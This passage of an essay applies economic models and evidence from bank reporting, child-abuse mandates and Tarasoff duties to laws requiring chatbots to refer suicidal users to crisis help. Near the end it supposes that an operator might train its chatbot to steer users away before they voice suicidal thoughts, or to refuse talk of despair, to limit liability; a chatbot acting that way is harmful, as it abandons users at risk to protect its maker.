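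Raising liability can first reduce a behavior and then increase it, because companies can redesign their products. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a firm that designs a medical AI tool and a physician who decides whether to use it for a disadvantaged group of patients. At low liability, the physician uses the tool too often, because the payment for using it outweighs the legal risk. At intermediate liability, the physician uses it too little. At high liability, the firm supplies a tool that is equally accurate for all patients, which lowers the physician's legal risk, and the physician overuses it again. The result does not transfer directly to chatbots, because a chatbot company is both designer and user. But it is a reason not to assume that doubling a penalty will double its effect.

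### Takáts's model of suspicious transactions

Banks must report customers who may be laundering money, and they face similarly one-sided penalties. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how this duty can fail.

The model has two players, a government and a bank, and a single transaction that may be money laundering. The bank decides whether to monitor the transaction, which costs money. If it does, it receives a signal that is right more often than not, then decides whether to file a report, at a further cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

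A report helps investigators only if the bank has looked at the transaction and picked it out from others, so the bank has to both monitor and report. One fine has to motivate both tasks. It must be high enough that the bank would rather pay for monitoring than risk the fine, but low enough that the bank does not report innocent-looking transactions just because a few of them will turn out to be laundering. If the fine is too high, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more from its reports than if it had reported nothing.

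The range of workable fines can be narrow or may not exist. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering, the signal is right nine times in ten, and the government uncovers 2% of the laundering that the bank does not report. If monitoring costs 2 and a report costs 1, Takáts's formulas give a range of workable fines from about 1,200 to 4,100. If a report costs only 0.1, no fine works, because careful monitoring is worth its cost to the bank only when the fine is at least about 1,100, but a bank that monitors will report everything once the fine passes 410.

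The general condition is that monitoring can cost at most (1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) times as much as reporting, where α is the probability of laundering and δ is the probability that the signal is right. In the example, that limit is 7.2. Lower reporting costs make the problem worse because only the cost of a report discourages the bank from filing one.

As fines rise, successful prosecutions increase and then fall back to the level they would have had without the bank's help. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it still pays for the monitoring and the reports. Takáts also concludes, counterintuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more, which makes the bank more likely to be fined for laundering it didn't report, so a smaller fine provides the same incentive. Similarly, if publicity about deaths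 leads more families and attorneys general to sue chatbot companies, an unchanged penalty could put more pressure on those companies than it did when legislators chose it.

His model suggests that the government could reduce over-reporting by lowering fines, or by promising banks with good reporting records a period free of them. It could also charge a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative and the bank does not bear that loss. To avoid burdening banks, it could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would preserve each bank's incentive to file fewer reports. The fee should rise as technology makes reporting cheaper.

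The evidence from banks is mixed. US reports grew while prosecutions fell, as the model predicts. But *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections in Italy led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Like the government in this model, New York and California penalize missed cases but not needless referrals. Like a bank, a chatbot operator has two tasks, detecting risk and referring users, but a banner is far cheaper than a paper report. An operator can even report without monitoring, which Takáts rules out for banks, by placing a crisis number permanently at the bottom of the screen. That alone probably wouldn't meet New York's requirement of reasonable efforts at detection, but it shows how little the cost of a message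 would restrain a company from referring users needlessly.

Bank reports and hotline messages go to different kinds of recipients, which weakens the comparison. A bank's report goes to an investigator who has too many reports and uses them to decide where to look. A hotline message goes to the user, who knows more about her own state of mind than the detector does. The phone number it gives her is still correct if the company has also shown it to many people who didn't need it. Excess referrals would reduce the value of useful ones only if users started ignoring them or hotlines became overloaded.

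Takáts's comparison with product warnings suggests how users might come to ignore crisis banners. Companies that fear lawsuits over omitted warnings add so many that customers stop reading them. Whether chatbot users ignore banners probably depends on what each person has experienced. A novelist who has dismissed forty banners while writing about a suicide may dismiss the next one on a night when she is in danger herself. A user seeing her first banner has no such habit, although she may have heard other people mock such banners.

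Hotlines become overloaded only if people who don't need them call anyway. A user who ignores the banner does not take up a counselor's time, which limits how bad overload and dilution can be at once. A company could also reduce dilution by varying its messages, briefly mentioning support after a vague remark and showing a prominent banner after a clear sign of crisis. A bank in the model cannot do this because it can only report or stay silent.

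The model fits third-party notification better than referral. A parent who has received five false alerts about a child may not hurry home after a sixth. False alarms can also cause teams that review flagged conversations to fall behind. OpenAI's reviewers aim to finish each case within an hour, and every false alarm makes that harder. Under Adam's Law, operators can choose to involve either parents or crisis lines, and dilution could affect whichever they choose.

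A fee for each referral could in principle correct the overshoot in the earlier example. A fee of about 8.2 would raise the company's threshold from 1% to the best level of 9%. But the company would also pay the fee for correct referrals, which would give it a new reason to keep people in distress off its product. Colorado's proposed accuracy figure would do less damage, since only false alarms would hurt the company's reputation.

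If dilution is a serious problem, people who have received many needless referrals should be less likely to follow one when they are in crisis, or waiting times at hotlines should grow as chatbots refer more users. If neither happens, a needless referral does little harm beyond brief annoyance, and the users' cost of 9 in the example would be too high, as would the estimate of how far the law overshoots.

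### When regulators can measure only part of the job

Besides setting a threshold, a company decides what its engineers and clinicians work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how incentives affect workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. They begin with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. This incentive may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

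Economists call this the multitask problem. In one version, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner unless the contractor puts some effort into these unmeasured tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the customer asks, so a contractor on a fixed fee does some of each task. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor would put all their effort into meeting the deadline, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

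If the same small team works on a chatbot's banners and its replies, a duty that rewards the measurable task of showing banners could draw effort away from the unmeasured work of writing good replies and make them worse.

It could also improve them, because work on one task can make the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show how much this matters. When the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is:

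B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort each extra unit on the measured task takes from the unmeasured one. Suppose an extra hour on banners, the measured task, is worth 1 and an extra hour on replies, the unmeasured task, is worth 4. If each hour on banners takes half an hour from replies, the best reward is 1 − (4 × ½) = −1, and a regulator should discourage work on banners. If each hour on banners adds half an hour to replies, the best reward is 1 + (4 × ½) = 3.

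Work on the crisis detector could help or hinder a chatbot company's work on the model's replies. Clinicians hired to check the detector might also review the replies, and conversations they label could help train both. But managers might consider the problem solved once the referral banner works. A company could protect the unmeasured work on replies by giving it to a separate team with its own budget, which is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to group tasks into jobs by how easily an employer can measure them. In their model, an employer can also encourage a neglected task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. For a companion chatbot, that could mean limiting how much the company may profit from keeping a distressed user talking.

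To test for a shift in effort, researchers could send the same simulated conversations to chatbots before and after a duty begins, count the banners, and have clinicians score the replies. More banners alongside worse replies would support the multitask account. Better replies alone would not refute it, since models are improving anyway. It would be stronger evidence against the account if replies improved at least as fast in products subject to the duty as in similar products that aren't.

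### Safe harbors and avoidance

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it has taken certain steps. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why such a rule can lead companies to do only the minimum. Under a negligence rule, courts hold a company liable only if it took less care than a set standard. A company that meets the standard pays nothing for accidents, and more care would raise its costs, so it does no more than the standard requires.

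Suppose displaying a hotline number costs a company 1 and leaves it with expected lawsuit costs of 14. Adding trained staff who follow up with users raises the company's spending to 5 but cuts expected lawsuit costs to 6. Without a safe harbor, the company pays a total of 15 for the number alone and 11 with the staff, so it hires them. If displaying the number protects it from all lawsuits, it pays 1 for the number alone and 5 with the staff, so it doesn't hire them. Even if legislators don't explicitly create this protection, a court could have much the same effect by treating a displayed number as proof of reasonable care.

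Shavell adds that a court cannot include in its standard care that it cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Companies will tend to neglect such care under a negligence rule, but strict liability would give them a reason to take it because they pay for harm however careful they were. Courts would probably find a chatbot's tone and the timing of its questions harder to observe than whether it displayed a phone number.

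A low legal minimum can still be sensible if lawsuits remain possible. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a regulator that can't tell how risky each company is and so has to set one standard for all of them. Under regulation alone, every company does exactly what the standard requires, which is too little for the most dangerous ones. Adding liability leads many of the riskier companies to do more, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone. With liability in place, a company whose chatbot acts as a romantic partner to isolated teenagers would have more reason to do more than show a referral banner than one whose chatbot mostly edits documents.

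Relying on lawsuits works only if harmed users are likely to sue and the company can pay. A start-up with few assets may treat bankruptcy as the most it can lose, and a family may never discover what a chatbot told a relative. In such cases, under the model, a stricter rule works better than relying on lawsuits.

If a safe harbor has this effect, companies protected by one should settle on nearly identical messages and do nothing more. Companies that kept adding human follow-up anyway would contradict the prediction. Anthropic's safety plans and OpenAI's trusted contacts go beyond the notification that New York and California specify. But families can still sue both companies, so these features are consistent with both Shavell's account of combining liability with regulation and a simple wish to help users.

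Fear of lawsuits can also drive a company out of a useful activity. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models companies whose products benefit society by more than the companies earn. Some of these products are safe enough that extra precautions would achieve nothing, but courts sometimes mistake them for unsafe ones and hold their makers liable for not taking precautions. Suppose a chatbot for practicing Spanish provides benefits worth 10, causes harm worth 1, and earns its maker 6. A crisis team would cost 8 and prevent none of the harm. If going without the team would cost an average of 7 in mistaken verdicts, the company loses money either way, so it withdraws the chatbot and society loses a net benefit of 9.

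A regulator could prevent this by identifying safe products in advance and protecting them from lawsuits. But regulators make mistakes too, so they would also protect some dangerous products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should fully remove liability only if even the careless companies do more good than harm. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce damages, so that some unsafe companies still stay out of the market. They suggest that full protection might suit some very beneficial drugs but not cars or airplanes.

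It is unclear whether companion chatbots resemble those drugs. A lonely user may gain a great deal from a chatbot that costs little, and losing it would then harm them. But a company may also earn more from a dependent user than the chatbot is worth to that user, in which case withdrawing it could be an improvement. The model cannot settle this question because it assumes that society gains more than companies do.

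Chatbot companies can also withdraw without closing a product. They can exclude teenagers, or train the chatbot to refuse any conversation about despair. A developer that licenses its model to companion apps could refuse to supply them, much like the lenders and architects Shavell calls "gatekeepers" because they can withhold something a risky business needs.

According to this theory, companies would avoid vulnerable users most where even a careful company can't predict whether it will be liable, and less where compliance offers some protection. If companies excluded these users just as often in places with little risk of lawsuits, something else would have to explain it. Adam's Law would be a poor test, because a company could ban teenagers just to save the cost of an audit, even if it trusted every court to judge it correctly.

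## Studies of earlier duties on professionals and banks

Teachers, bankers and therapists have worked for decades under laws that require them to report people they suspect or to warn people in danger. Their behavior under those laws is the closest available test of the economic models, which predict that companies will refer too many people or avoid risky users. The comparison has a large limit, because these professionals must give information about a person to somebody else, such as a hotline worker, a government agency or a potential victim, while New York and California require only a message to the user.

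### Child abuse: more reports or more children found

US states require certain professionals, including teachers, doctors and police officers, to report suspected child abuse and neglect. Some states have universal reporting, which extends the duty to every adult. The Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017) put their number at 18. If people who fear penalties report too readily, universal reporting should produce more reports, and investigators should substantiate a smaller share of them.

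*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) found partial support for this in the records of 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. States with universal reporting did not have higher rates of total or substantiated reports than other states. But investigators in those states were less likely to substantiate a given report, and this effect was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for reports from professionals.

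Those results seem inconsistent, since the same number of reports and a lower chance of substantiation should mean fewer substantiated cases. They probably differ because a comparison of about fifty state rates can detect only large differences, while a model of 200,000 individual children can detect small ones.

Universal reporting may also change who reports. Members of the public were more likely to report in states that had it. In *Preventing Child Abuse*, Raz, a physician and historian of medicine, adds that some groups of professionals made fewer reports in those states, although investigators generally substantiate professionals' reports more often than the public's. Raz concludes that these policies did not help identify more children at risk.

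Earlier data were more favorable. In *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties*, Palusci and Vandervort (2014) used figures for 2000 and adjusted for poverty, unemployment, crime and other local conditions. They found that counties in universal-reporting states had higher rates of both total and substantiated reports. When they separated the reports by type of maltreatment, however, only substantiated neglect was more common.

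Neglect is hard to separate from poverty. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) notes that every state's definition of maltreatment includes at least one factor related to income. A law that leads neighbors to report families who can't afford heating could raise the number of substantiated neglect cases without uncovering much cruelty.

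Child Trends, a research organization, used national records for 2019 to compare states by whether they had universal reporting, allowed mandated reporters to remain anonymous, or required them to have training. Overall, none of the three policies was related to how likely investigators were to substantiate a report. In states with each policy, investigators were less likely to substantiate reports of neglect alone than other reports, and Child Trends concludes that the policies do not help people recognize neglect. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because neglect may be harder to substantiate everywhere, and the brief does not give the size of the gap in states without the policies.

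| Study | Data | Rate of reports under universal reporting | Rate of substantiated reports | Chance that a report is substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palusci and Vandervort | Large counties, 2000 | Higher | Higher, but by type only for neglect | — |
| Ho and colleagues | Physical abuse, 2013 | No difference | No difference | Lower |
| Child Trends | All types, 2019 | — | — | No overall difference |

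All three studies compare states at one point in time, so none can establish what the laws caused. For example, a state might adopt universal reporting after a scandal that also makes its residents and investigators more alert.

Pennsylvania, for example, changed its law on reporting child abuse after a scandal. An assistant on Penn State's football team had told a supervisor that he saw Jerry Sandusky assault a boy, but the report went no further. Sandusky eventually went to prison for sexually abusing ten boys. Pennsylvania then required most people who work with children to report suspicions directly to a state hotline, as part of a package of 21 child protection measures.

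Calls surged soon after the package took effect in 2015. The state's auditor general found that caseworkers failed to answer 41,990 hotline calls that year, or 22% of the total. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, had predicted in 2011 that such a change would flood hotlines with false reports and leave workers less time for children in real danger. The unanswered calls fit that prediction, but the auditor also blamed inadequate staffing, and nobody knows how many of the missed calls were urgent. Raz writes that the new requirements also led to long waits and unnecessary reports in Philadelphia.

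The Center for Health Journalism and Raz show that Pennsylvania's hotline was overloaded. Neither compares the state's substantiated cases before and after the change, so their accounts don't establish whether it found more abused children. Raz cites other research in which substantiation rates fell in overburdened systems. Rates could fall because the extra reports are weaker, or because investigators have less time to gather evidence for each one.

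The best evidence in favor of a reporting duty comes from Australia. On January 1, 2009, Western Australia began requiring certain professionals to report suspected child sexual abuse. Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016), in *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification*, examined seven years of the state's reports, from before and after the duty began. Reports rose substantially, and the duty may also have helped the authorities identify more abused children.

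Mandate Now, a British group that campaigns for reporting laws, welcomed the study as the first hard facts in a debate full of rhetoric. The group has an interest in the result, but the study does have an advantage over the American ones because it compares a state with its own past. Its main weakness is that a new law usually comes with publicity and training, which could increase reports even without a legal duty.

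A duty to report can help investigators find more abused children even as it makes reports less accurate. Suppose investigators substantiate 40 of 100 reports before a law and 80 of 300 after it. The share they substantiate falls from 40% to 27%, but they find twice as many abused children. They also investigate 220 families without substantiating abuse, up from 60. Whether the law was worthwhile depends on how much the authorities help the 40 additional children and how much they harm the 160 additional families.

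The Australian and American results may differ because the laws added different groups of reporters. Western Australia placed a new duty on people who see children through their jobs. Universal reporting in the US extends an existing duty to the rest of the public, although professionals already make more than two thirds of reports. The first group required to report can probably bring in more undetected cases than groups added later.

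### Why substantiation is an imperfect measure

US agencies accept roughly 2 million reports a year for investigation or another response, and substantiate about 600,000 of them. The other 1.4 million are not necessarily false alarms. An investigator may fail to substantiate a report because nothing happened or because there is too little evidence, and Child Trends points out that personal and systemic biases can also influence the decision.

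Bias can also enter earlier, when clinicians decide whom to report. Raz writes that they report too many poor and minority families and too few white and privileged ones. If investigators share those biases, they may substantiate reports that clinicians should not have made, and the system will appear more accurate than it is.

Substantiation rates also leave out children whom nobody reported. Australian agencies substantiated between 3,400 and 4,800 cases of child sexual abuse each year from 2004 to 2013, according to the Truth Justice and Healing Council, which coordinated the Catholic Church's response to a national inquiry into abuse. The council accepts that the true number was much higher. A reporting law could have a high substantiation rate and still miss most abused children. Colorado's proposed accuracy figure has the same weakness.

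Substantiation also does not measure whether children became safer. An investigation can lead to help, but it can also subject a child to questioning, a physical examination or temporary removal from home. Some families avoid services to prevent an investigation. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, a 2024 review of research on migrant families in Australia, describes pregnant teenagers who stayed away from prenatal care because they knew that health workers had to report abuse. But it also describes children who reported abuse themselves and asked the authorities to remove them from their parents' care.

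### Banks: when more reports are not worse reports

US figures are consistent with Takáts's prediction that excessive fines lead banks to file too many reports, which makes the reports less useful. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, report that US deposit-taking institutions filed 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007, while the quality of the information declined. Fear of penalties may not explain the whole increase, because Congress extended the law to cover terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

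Like the US, the Netherlands first relied on fixed rules, such as reporting every transaction above a certain amount, and then gave banks more freedom to judge what looked suspicious. Governments hoped that this risk-based approach would reduce useless reports. Excluding those from money-transfer businesses, Dutch reports did fall, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Banks filed 5,900 of the 2007 reports, and the government's financial intelligence unit judged 48% of them suspicious enough to send to prosecutors.

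Unger and van Waarden attribute the contrast to legal culture. American banks expected severe penalties and lawsuits, so they reported defensively, while Dutch banks dealt with their regulators more cooperatively and informally. Dutch banks also only had to report "unusual" transactions, and a government agency then decided which were suspicious. A second check like this can keep a bank's false alarms from reaching the police.

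The Dutch figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. The 2005 rules also raised the threshold at which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, so some of the decline came from a narrower duty. With money-transfer businesses included, the total rose to 214,040 in 2007, largely because two major firms had come under the duty. The 48% figure covers only one year and can't show that quality improved. Unger and van Waarden infer an improvement mainly because the Netherlands had a much higher relative number of money-laundering convictions than the US, but differences between the two countries' prosecutors could also explain that gap.

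The decline did not last either. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since described a sharp rise in banks' reports of unusual transactions as banks tightened their compliance. According to Vixio, a trade publication, Dutch ministers now speak of an "overreaction" by banks and supervisors that has burdened ordinary customers. Despite the country's cooperative legal culture, banks apparently behaved defensively once they came under more pressure.

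The strongest test comes from Italy, where researchers could observe individual banks before and after inspections. Gara and colleagues had data on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them and took disciplinary action against 192. The researchers matched inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and compared how their reporting changed.

After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report. Low-risk reports rose by about 1.6 per bank each quarter and high-risk reports by about 1.7, and the share of high-risk reports did not change significantly. Under the threshold rule, this share should fall if banks merely become more cautious, so the result suggests that they also became better at finding suspicious transactions, or had been failing to report some obvious ones.

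Reports that the banks themselves rated high-risk rose by 17%, while those they rated low-risk rose by 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have worked harder and believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to appear diligent. The disagreement between the two sets of ratings is a good reason for regulators not to let companies grade their own referrals.

Almost the entire effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which ranged from a reprimand to a request for a fine. Inspections without such action had little measurable effect on the number of reports. This also helps explain why the quality of reports did not fall, since inspectors probably disciplined banks that had been reporting too little. The study is less informative about what would happen if regulators pressed banks that were already reporting carefully.

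Inspectors did not choose banks at random, so the estimate is reliable only if the researchers accounted for whatever influenced the choice. The researchers adjusted for each bank's size, region, past reports and compliance record. The result is more credible because inspected and uninspected banks had followed similar trends before the inspections.

Other Italian research reached a less favorable conclusion about an earlier change, the adoption of the risk-based approach. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied 2009 to 2012, after that change, and found that false alarms probably increased while missed cases probably fell. The researchers inferred the fall in missed cases from their model, because nobody could directly observe the transactions that banks failed to report.

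The two Italian studies are compatible because one examines a new rule for every bank and the other examines pressure on particular banks, many of which had broken the rules. In both, banks under more pressure probably caught more laundering. Neither study supports the extreme case in Takáts's model, in which reports become worthless.

### Therapists: the Tarasoff duty

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar later murdered her, and her parents sued.

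*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) describes two California Supreme Court rulings on therapists' duties. In 1974, the court held that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976, it replaced this with a broader duty to use "reasonable care to protect the intended victim", which a therapist might meet by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Many states then adopted duties of their own, while others only permit therapists to break confidentiality.

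Critics warned from the start that the duty could cause violence by leaving dangerous people with less help. Patients might hide violent thoughts or leave treatment, and therapists might refuse to treat the patients most likely to expose them to a lawsuit.

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, tested whether homicides rose after states adopted these duties. Edwards analyzed death records from 1981 to 2003 with a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time while removing national trends and permanent differences between states. The analysis also adjusted for unemployment, policing, alcohol taxes, drug use and other influences.

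*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) estimates that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. An earlier version of the paper reported the same percentage, or roughly 39 deaths per state each year. Laws that only permitted therapists to warn had no significant effect.

Several checks support the estimate. The effect was about seven percentage points larger for homicides by people who were not strangers to the victim, which makes sense because the duty usually requires an identifiable victim. Edwards found no consistent effect on car theft, larceny or robbery, which probably would have risen too if the laws had merely coincided with a general crime wave. Homicides also did not rise in the years just before a duty began.

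The size of the effect is still hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that were also true in the US, and the duty affected only this group, its members would have to commit 50% more homicides to raise the national total by 5%. Edwards replies that the affected group is larger, because it includes people the duty kept out of treatment. Even so, most patients never threaten anyone, and many may not know the duty exists.

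The timing of the laws is also a problem. Of the 32 states that Edwards classifies as having a mandatory or probably mandatory duty, 18 acquired it between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides in many cities. Edwards tried to adjust for crack using cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but acknowledges that good measures of crack use are scarce. Edwards found no effect on robbery, which is somewhat reassuring because crack would probably have increased robberies as well.

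States adopted the duty at different times, so the model also partly compares new adopters with states that already had it. If the effect grows over the years, as it may in Edwards's data, these comparisons can distort the estimated average effect. An earlier version of the analysis found a 9.5% increase, so the estimate is sensitive to how Edwards built the model.

### Which states had a duty?

Edwards's result depends on which states had a mandatory duty and when, but legal researchers disagree about this. Edwards's 32 states include Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina, where courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty in a suitable case. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) counts 28 states whose statutes impose a mandatory duty. Johnson and colleagues cite another survey that found 27 states with a mandatory duty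 under either statutes or court decisions.

Studies have classified Virginia and North Carolina in opposite ways. Edwards classifies Virginia as having no duty, because its supreme court rejected one in 1995, and North Carolina as probably having a mandatory one. Soulier and colleagues treat Virginia's statute as mandatory and report that North Carolina's courts have said there is no such duty.

Random classification errors would usually make a real effect look smaller. But errors correlated with homicide trends could create a false effect or hide a real one, and even a few misclassified states can matter in a sample of about fifty. Edwards checked for other possible problems by changing the laws' start dates and leaving out the most influential states, and the results held.

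Edwards also estimated separate effects for duties set by legislatures, duties set by courts, and duties that courts had only hinted at, and could not distinguish between the three effects. Therapists may respond to any sign of legal risk, however weak. Alternatively, the estimates may reflect something other than the duty, since a hint in a court opinion seems unlikely to change therapy as much as a statute does.

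### Suicide, and the missing evidence on how the duty works

In *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, Edwards (2013) applied a similar approach to suicide. States with mandatory duties had about 9% more suicides among teenagers, but no increase among adults. The duty concerns threats to other people, so any effect on suicide would be a side effect. One possible cause is that young patients stopped trusting therapists to keep what they said private.

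The adult result complicates the explanation for homicides. If the duty led many adults to leave therapy or hide their thoughts, adult suicides should probably have risen as well. The duty may have deterred only potentially violent adults, who may be too few to affect the suicide rate, but then such a large increase in homicides is harder to explain.

The suicide findings also affect how to interpret the homicide analysis, in which Edwards adjusted for each state's suicide rate as a measure of its residents' mental health. If the duty itself increases suicides, this adjustment may remove part of the effect Edwards was trying to measure, or distort it.

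Edwards did not test which of the proposed channels was responsible. The evidence is mostly therapists' own accounts. In surveys that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 said that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and by 1993, 60% saw at least some reluctance to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards acknowledges that therapists disliked the duty and had a reason to exaggerate its harm. There is even less evidence that they turned risky patients away.

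Research on other reporting duties makes the first channel more plausible. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a 2026 review, cites US studies in which people who knew about a duty to report were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal ideation. These findings support the idea that patients withhold information, but not any particular estimate of how many die as a result.

The California therapists' association, CAMFT, describes a case in which parents sued a psychiatrist for not telling them that their daughter was at risk of suicide. The appeals court declined to extend the Tarasoff duty to such cases, reasoning that a broad duty to disclose could destroy the patient's relationship with the therapist and make suicide more likely.

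### How often therapists lost in court

Therapists' fear of the duty seems out of proportion to how often courts found them liable. Soulier and colleagues found 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006 in which someone had sued a mental health professional or institution for failing to warn or protect. The defendants won 47, and appeals courts sent 17 back for further proceedings. Plaintiffs won six, and four of those verdicts rested on a Tarasoff duty.

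Mandatory statutes appeared to protect clinicians. Courts sent back about 20% of the cases from states with these statutes, compared with 50% (seven of 14) from states that only permit a warning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a handful of different rulings could have erased it.

A mandate might help the professionals it binds, because many of these statutes apply only when a patient has communicated a threat against an identifiable victim. A therapist who heard no such threat therefore has a strong defense. In one Virginia case, a 21-year-old man left a psychiatric hospital against medical advice and killed his mother three days later. His father sued, but the man had not communicated a threat against her to his therapist, and the defendants won. A law that only permits warnings leaves courts more room to decide afterward what the therapist should have done.

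The same rule gives therapists a reason not to ask patients about violent thoughts. Edwards suggests that therapists may avoid the subject, or may explain the law so thoroughly that patients know what to leave out. The therapist then faces little legal risk but doesn't learn much about how dangerous the patient is.

The review omits most settlements and most trial verdicts that nobody appealed. Soulier and colleagues asked two insurers about this gap, and neither listed Tarasoff claims as a separate category of payouts, so the review seems unlikely to have missed many losses.

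Referring a patient to care did not always protect a therapist, however. In a California case, a father told his son's therapist, Dr. Goldstein, that the son had threatened the new partner of the son's former girlfriend. Goldstein advised hospital treatment, and the son was admitted. Another psychiatrist discharged him over Goldstein's objections, and a day later the son killed the partner and himself. An appeals court held that Goldstein could be liable for not warning the victim. California psychiatrists and others then lobbied for a clearer law, which took effect in 2007 and treats a warning as only one way to meet the duty.

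Herbert and Young (2002) argued in *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* that a jury would be unlikely to accept a referral as sufficient after a death, when an expert could testify that the therapist should have done more. They concluded that the duty to protect was in practice a duty to warn. Similarly, even if a statute requires only a crisis referral, a chatbot company may begin notifying relatives as well if it expects juries to ask why it told nobody.

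### What carries over to chatbots

Evidence on how regulated people and companies respond to legal risk applies to crisis referrals as well as third-party notification. Italian banks changed their reporting mainly after regulators took action against them, so an attorney general's first case against a chatbot operator may change operators' behavior more than the statute did. Therapists reacted to the risk of liability even though they were rarely held liable, which suggests that chatbot companies may also become defensive before any court rules against them.

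A duty's effect probably also depends on what companies were doing before it was imposed. Western Australia's new reporting duty and Italy's disciplinary actions both seem to have uncovered real cases, probably because people had been missing many of them. A referral duty could likewise uncover real cases at a small companion app that has never tried to detect suicidal ideation. It would add less at a large company that already shows crisis banners, where stricter penalties might mainly produce more false alarms.

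Like therapists, chatbot operators have an incentive not to ask about danger. New York's and California's duties begin when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, much as many therapists' duties begin when a patient communicates a threat. An operator could reduce its legal risk by training its chatbot to change the subject before the user says anything explicit. Nobody has measured how often therapists avoided the subject in this way, so their experience is a reason to test chatbots for the behavior but doesn't show that it is happening.

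Pennsylvania's overloaded hotline mainly shows a risk of third-party notification, where someone has to decide whether to act on each alert. Needless banners would cause a similar overload only if many of the users who saw them contacted a crisis line.

Edwards's estimates also concern duties to notify third parties. The proposed harm depends on patients fearing that a therapist will reveal what they say, and a crisis banner reveals nothing to anyone. These studies therefore don't justify predicting that referral duties will increase suicides by 9%, or at all. The result for teenagers is more relevant to laws that require alerts to parents, but the comparison is still loose because the Tarasoff duty covers threats to others and therapists know their patients far better than a chatbot company knows its users.

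Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient before giving it reported that it had no effect on their relationship or improved it, while therapists who gave no notice reported damage. A chatbot company that had to contact the woman's sister could therefore tell the woman first, explain what the message would say, and ask whether she had meant that she wanted to leave the city.

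## Tests of detection: missed cases and false alarms

In the earlier example of 10,000 users, most of the people the detector flagged were not at risk. In practice, the proportion of flags that are false alarms depends on the share of users at risk and on how often the detector is wrong in real conversations. Researchers have estimated both, but the estimates are less reliable than they appear.

### How often users express suicidal thoughts

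The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI said these initial estimates might change materially. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of how people with mental health concerns use chatbots, still cited the 0.15% figure.

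That figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who express just a passive wish to be dead. New York's and California's duties apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts of any kind, so they probably cover more than 0.15% of users.

OpenAI also needed a detector to produce its estimate, and false alarms can inflate a count of something rare. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. If a company simply counted flags, wrongly flagging one user in 1,000 would add about 0.1 percentage points, a large error when the true share is 0.15%. OpenAI did not explain in the post how it corrected for this.

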